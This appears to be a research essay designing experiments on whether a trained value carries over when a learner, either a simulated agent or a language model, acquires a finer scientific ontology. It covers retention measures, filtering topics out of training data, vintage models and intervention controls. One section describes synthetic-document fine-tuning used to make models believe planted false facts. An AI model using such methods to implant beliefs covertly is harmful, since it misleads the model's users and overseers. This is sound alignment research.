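The effect of a value is the difference it makes to the learner's choices. Suppose that after the lessons about units, an agent pays in 88 per cent of everyday choices in which a grazer is in danger, and in 12 per cent of similar choices in which only a heap is. The effect in everyday terms is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. In unit-level choices the agent pays 62 per cent of the time for a grazer and 22 per cent for a heap, so the effect is 0.40. Retention is the second effect divided by the first:

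retention = effect under the new description / effect under the old description = 0.40 / 0.76 ≈ 0.53.

The agent has carried over about half its concern. The experimenter measures both effects after the shift because the lessons may also have made the agent forget part of its value. If the everyday effect had been 0.90 beforehand, dividing 0.40 by 0.90 would give 0.44, but this would attribute to the new ontology a loss that also affected familiar situations. She should still report the fall in the everyday effect from 0.90 to 0.76 separately. She should not calculate retention when the everyday effect is very small, since an agent with effects of 0.04 and 0.05 would have a retention of 0.8 despite having hardly any of the value.

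The amount of fuel needed to protect a grazer also affects measured retention. Suppose an agent values a grazer's safety at 10 units of fuel under the old, everyday description and 7.5 under the new, unit-level one. If protection always requires 6 units, the agent protects the grazer every time under both descriptions, and retention looks perfect. If it always requires 8, the agent never protects the grazer under the new description, and retention looks like zero. The experimenter can avoid this by spreading the amounts evenly between 0 and 10. The agent then protects the grazer in all the everyday choices and three quarters of the unit-level ones, so measured retention is 0.75, which matches the ratio of the two values.

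With prices spread in this way, the worked example about the sick friend predicts how much retention each group should show. There the value was 10 under each of the n trained descriptions and k × 10n/(n + 1) under a new one with a link of strength k, so retention should be

k × n/(n + 1).

| Descriptions rewarded (n) | Full link (k = 1) | Half link (k = 0.5) | No link (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
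| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0 |

We don't know k in advance, but if it is positive and the same for every group, the third group should retain nearly twice as much as the first. Real networks won't follow such a simple formula closely, but a steady rise from 1 to 16 descriptions would still be much better evidence for Pope's mechanism than a high score in a single group. The first two groups also offer an easier test, because the experimenter never rewarded them under some of the everyday descriptions. An agent that learned to protect grazers by their outlines but ignores their calls is unlikely to do better with units.

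With 500 choices of each of the four kinds, chance alone would make the retention of 0.53 uncertain by about 0.08 either way. Differences between networks probably add more uncertainty than that. Two agents with the same training but different random starting weights may end up with different links, so each group needs at least ten agents. Training that many is practical in a small simulated world, whereas Tice and colleagues could train each of their language models only once.

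### A language model that has never read about cells

Grazers are very different from people, and the agents know only about their field. The second experiment uses a language model, which can learn from ordinary writing what people are like and how they treat each other. The experimenter removes cell biology from the model's training text, trains the model to protect people in everyday situations, and then teaches it the biology. Finally, the experimenter gives the model choices in which a laboratory report is the only sign that someone is in danger.

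Researchers already know a good deal about removing a topic from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build models that could not easily help anyone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8 per cent of the documents. Models with 6.9 billion weights then learned little about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no harm to unrelated abilities.

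In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases about medicine from the training data but tried to keep biology. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as these models with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model would have needed about one thirtieth of the computing to match the result.

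The experiment needs to remove text more selectively than either of these. The model should learn nothing about cells but keep ordinary knowledge of illness, injury and death, which it needs to care about people sensibly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows how hard this is when filtering whole documents. Its small model learned from Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology, while a strong one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment because they probably contained biology too. The strong filter would also remove much of what the model could learn about being ill. Removing words and phrases looks more promising, since it can delete a remark about blood cells but keep the rest of the patient's story, along with unrelated uses of the word, such as prison cells.

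Some biology will probably get through the filter. Rathi and Radford recalled that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents, and *DETER* (2026), a later study of removing medical knowledge, notes that the model trains as usual on any document the filter misses. So before the lessons begin, the experimenter should check that the model does no better than chance on questions about cells. *DETER* also examines a more aggressive method that trains the model against the unwanted topic. This makes sense for security but would spoil the experiment, because a model that has learned to avoid biology might respond oddly to a laboratory report for reasons unrelated to its values.

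Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data can also be hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning the removed topics through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That suited O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to stop other people from restoring the knowledge, but in this experiment the experimenter has to restore it herself. Basic cell biology may be easier to restore than advanced virology, but she should plan for a lot of training. The filtered models could still answer questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so she could instead include a page of biology with each choice. That would show whether the model can apply its early values to a description it has just been given, but not what happens when the description becomes part of how it understands the world.

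### Teaching the biology

The experimenter could teach the lessons with synthetic-document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, as if a fact were true, and another model is trained on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each document, their models mentioned the new fact when answering unrelated questions. That would make the everyday test here harder to interpret, because a model that mentions cells whenever a person comes up no longer has a separate everyday description. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on 10,000 documents per fact.

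Slocum and colleagues taught their models false facts, for instance that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, so that they could tell what the documents had added. They then tested how deeply each model believed the fact. They asked it for estimates that depended on the fact only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, and argued against the fact over several turns of conversation. They also trained probes to see whether the model represented the fact internally as it did true statements. Plausible falsehoods passed most of these tests, but those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, were more fragile.

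A model that has never read about cells might find biology easy or hard to accept. Nothing in its training text contradicts the claim that people consist of cells, and Slocum and colleagues' models easily accepted recent events that their training text didn't contradict. But a model that knows only everyday accounts may find it far-fetched that a person is a colony of trillions of tiny living things. Biology is also a connected body of knowledge, whereas Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts. O'Brien and colleagues had less success teaching false biology with documents they had altered one at a time, and suspected that the documents gave the models no coherent picture. The lessons should therefore all follow one detailed account of how cells live and die and how this affects the body.

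The documents also have to avoid teaching the value. An ordinary textbook describes some changes in cells as diseases and others as recoveries, so a model could learn directly from it that some of them are bad. The documents would have to report that one kind of cell destroys another and that the person then weakens and stops breathing, without calling anything healthy, harmful or sad. This is hard because even the word "damage" implies a judgement.

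The experimenter also needs to account for any concern for people that the model absorbed from novels and other training text, rather than from the value she trained. She could train a second model, for just as long, to protect ships instead of people. The second model's choices would show how much concern for people comes from the text alone, and she could subtract that amount from the first model's effect under each description.

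### Models that read only old books

An experimenter could train a model on text written before a discovery instead of removing the discovery from modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call models that learn only from historical text "vintage language models", a phrase they take from Owain Evans. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to write as if it lived in the past did not produce convincing results, and that readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's writing from real period text. Training from scratch on period text was the only method sure to avoid anachronism.

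A test with cells would need a model trained only on text from before cell theory, which dates from about 1839. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several English models, but even the oldest was trained on text from as late as 1875, so none is suitable. Each could instead learn about a later discovery that changed how scientists describe people.

| Model | Last year of its text | Weights (billions) | A later discovery about the body |
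|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1.0 | Cells |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | The brain consists of separate nerve cells (about 1890) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | Hormones (1902) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | Nerves signal with chemicals (1921) |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | Genes consist of DNA (1944) |

Liu (2026) trained Lüshi-1840, the one exception, on 12,262 Classical Chinese books that he had selected as older than 1840. The books carried no dates, so his program first assigned each one to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It therefore mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The corrected collection still contains at least four books that seem to be later than 1840, as well as a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Those notes might contain modern ideas about the body, so an experimenter would have to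 remove them and retrain the model. This is feasible, because Liu's training run took 21 hours on one chip.

The English models also leak, though not much. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events after their last year of text, and no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 per cent of these. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that their library had filed under the year of the first volume. But they warned that later social values could also have leaked in and would be hard to detect, which is a more serious problem for an experiment on values than a leaked date.

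Another problem is that these models may be too weak to interpret a laboratory report, however long the lessons last. An instruction-tuned version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6 per cent of the earlier events it was asked about, and the corresponding version of talkie managed 35 per cent. However, talkie has a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of training on modern text, which talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers for controlled comparisons. If both models were taught the same value, the modern one would show what happens when a model's earlier training already covered DNA.

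Value training must not bring in modern ideas either. To train TypewriterLM to follow instructions, Luo and colleagues built every answer from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". An experimenter could build the everyday choices for value training from period stories in the same way, to keep biological terms out.

### Controls

Both experiments need a control group that gets the same amount of training on unrelated facts. One set of agents could learn how clouds form over the field while the others learn about units, and one copy of the language model could read 40,000 documents about volcanoes. If the control learners' everyday concern falls as much as that of the learners who studied biology, the loss is ordinary forgetting rather than an effect of the new ontology.

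Another group should learn all about units or cells before reward teaches them the value, with the rewarded choices still described only in everyday terms. Their results would show how well a value extends to the finer description when the ontology doesn't change after the value is learned. If this group retains 0.9 and the main group retains 0.5, learning the new description later makes the value carry over less well. If both retain 0.9, the value carries over equally well in either order, and Pope's point about timing doesn't matter.

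Rewards and corrections must stop before the lessons on the new description begin, or the learner may learn the value again under that description, as in the example of the sick friend. A few spare copies of each learner could receive such rewards afterwards, to show how quickly they relearn the value. The main copies should never get feedback on unit-level or cell-level choices, including during the test.

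The experimenter also has to know that the learner recognises what the finer description refers to. Before she concludes that a language model doesn't care about the person in a laboratory report, she should ask what the report is about and what will happen next. A good answer would describe a living person whose blood is failing and who will die without treatment. She should ask a separate copy of the model, because one that has just written the word "person" may respond to that word and not to the description of cells. She can't infer understanding from appropriate behaviour alone, since Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

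### Making the learner use the finer description

An agent could score well on unit-level choices by relying on everyday clues left in the scene, so the hardest version of the test uses dangers that the everyday descriptions can't reveal. An agent has to open one of two valves. Both let in a colourless liquid, and for a long time the grazer will look, sound and weigh the same whichever valve the agent opens. But one liquid stops a certain kind of unit from dividing, which will kill the grazer much later. An agent that uses only its everyday descriptions has to guess. To do better, it must predict what will happen to the units and use that prediction to choose. The language model could face a similar choice between two treatments for someone who feels equally well on both, when only the report shows that one of them is destroying the cells that make new blood.

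An agent could pass the test in two ways. It might predict from the units that the grazer will die, and then react to that death as it always has. Or it might have attached its value directly to certain arrangements of units. Only the first way uses the shared code in Pope's mechanism, and the experimenter has to intervene inside the network to tell which one the agent used.

She first uses everyday choices to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes scenes in which a grazer is in danger from scenes in which it isn't. She then removes this pattern while the agent is making choices about units. If the effect drops from 0.40 to 0.05, but only to 0.38 when she removes a random pattern of the same size, the agent's concern depended on the old representation. If it stays near 0.40 either way, the agent protects grazers for some other reason. She can also add the pattern while the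 agent looks at a heap of loose units, and see whether it starts to give something up to protect the heap.

The agent may also need this pattern to predict that the grazer will die. If so, removing the pattern would make the agent ignorant, which looks the same as making it indifferent. The experimenter should therefore block the pattern only where it enters the part of the network that makes decisions, and confirm that the predictions stay accurate. She can build the simulated agent with separate parts for prediction and decision-making. A language model isn't divided so cleanly, so the same result would be less conclusive there.

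### What each explanation predicts

Pope's mechanism and its rivals mostly make the same predictions about everyday life, and the experiments are useful because their predictions differ in other cases. In the table, the learner understands the finer description and, unless noted, receives no reward after the shift.

| Explanation | Everyday effect after the shift | Retention when only the finer description can guide the choice | Change from 1 to 16 early descriptions | Telltale result |
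|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope's mechanism | Stays high | Well above zero | Rises | Blocking the old representation removes concern under both descriptions |
| The learner doesn't use the finer description in decisions | Stays high | Near zero | None | The learner predicts the death correctly and doesn't act on it |
| Continuing reward | Stays high | Near zero at first | None | Retention climbs once rewards for finer-level choices begin |
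| The value depends on familiar sensations | High while they are present | Near zero | None | Concern returns when a face or a call is added |
| Frozen value | Falls if learning changes the old representation | Unreliable | Little, if the representation changes a lot | Restoring the old representation restores the concern |
| Value systematization | May rise or fall | High or low, depending on the simpler value | Hard to predict | One simple rule explains the choices, including odd ones about heaps |

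A frozen value is the easiest to misread. If the lessons rotate the old representation by 60 degrees, the everyday effect and the unit-level effect may both fall by half, so retention, which is the ratio between them, will look unchanged. Detecting the loss requires a comparison with the everyday effect measured before the shift.

Value systematization makes the vaguest predictions and may take the longest to test. *Value systematization* compares the process to grokking, in which a network keeps training after its error has stopped improving and then becomes much better at new examples. A learner that still seems to hold its old value just after the biology lessons might reorganise it much later. The experimenter should therefore keep training some copies on prediction and repeat the whole test at intervals. She should also score borderline choices, such as those about heaps, separately.

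### Results that would refute the claim

The most damaging result for Pope would be a failure by the agents best placed to succeed. Suppose the agents with 16 early descriptions still protect grazers in everyday choices, identify them correctly from lists of units and predict their deaths, but give up no more to save a grazer than to save a heap when the choice is about units. If the experimenter had said in advance that retention below 0.1 would count as failure, and most of these agents fell below it, the central part of the claim would be false for that kind of learner. Pope said only that many kinds of learning process would be robust, so failure in one kind of network wouldn't refute him. The same failure in several designs with different training methods, and in the language model, would be hard for him to explain away.

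Values could also carry over for a reason other than Pope's. If agents retained 0.6 of their concern whether they had trained under 1, 4 or 16 descriptions, early variety would have made no difference, and the second part of his claim would fail even though the value survived. That part would also fail if a language model kept its concern for people in laboratory reports when the experimenter blocked the old representation. And if values extended only when the designer had added a special routine for finding old concepts in new models, Pope would be wrong that the robustness needs no such routine.

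Some failures should not count against the claim. A learner that can't tell a grazer from a heap has not yet learned the new ontology. If a learner loses as much concern after reading about an unrelated subject, such as volcanoes, as it does after learning the new scientific model, the loss is due to forgetting. And an agent that protects a heap of living units because they came from a grazer may have answered a question that its early experience left open.
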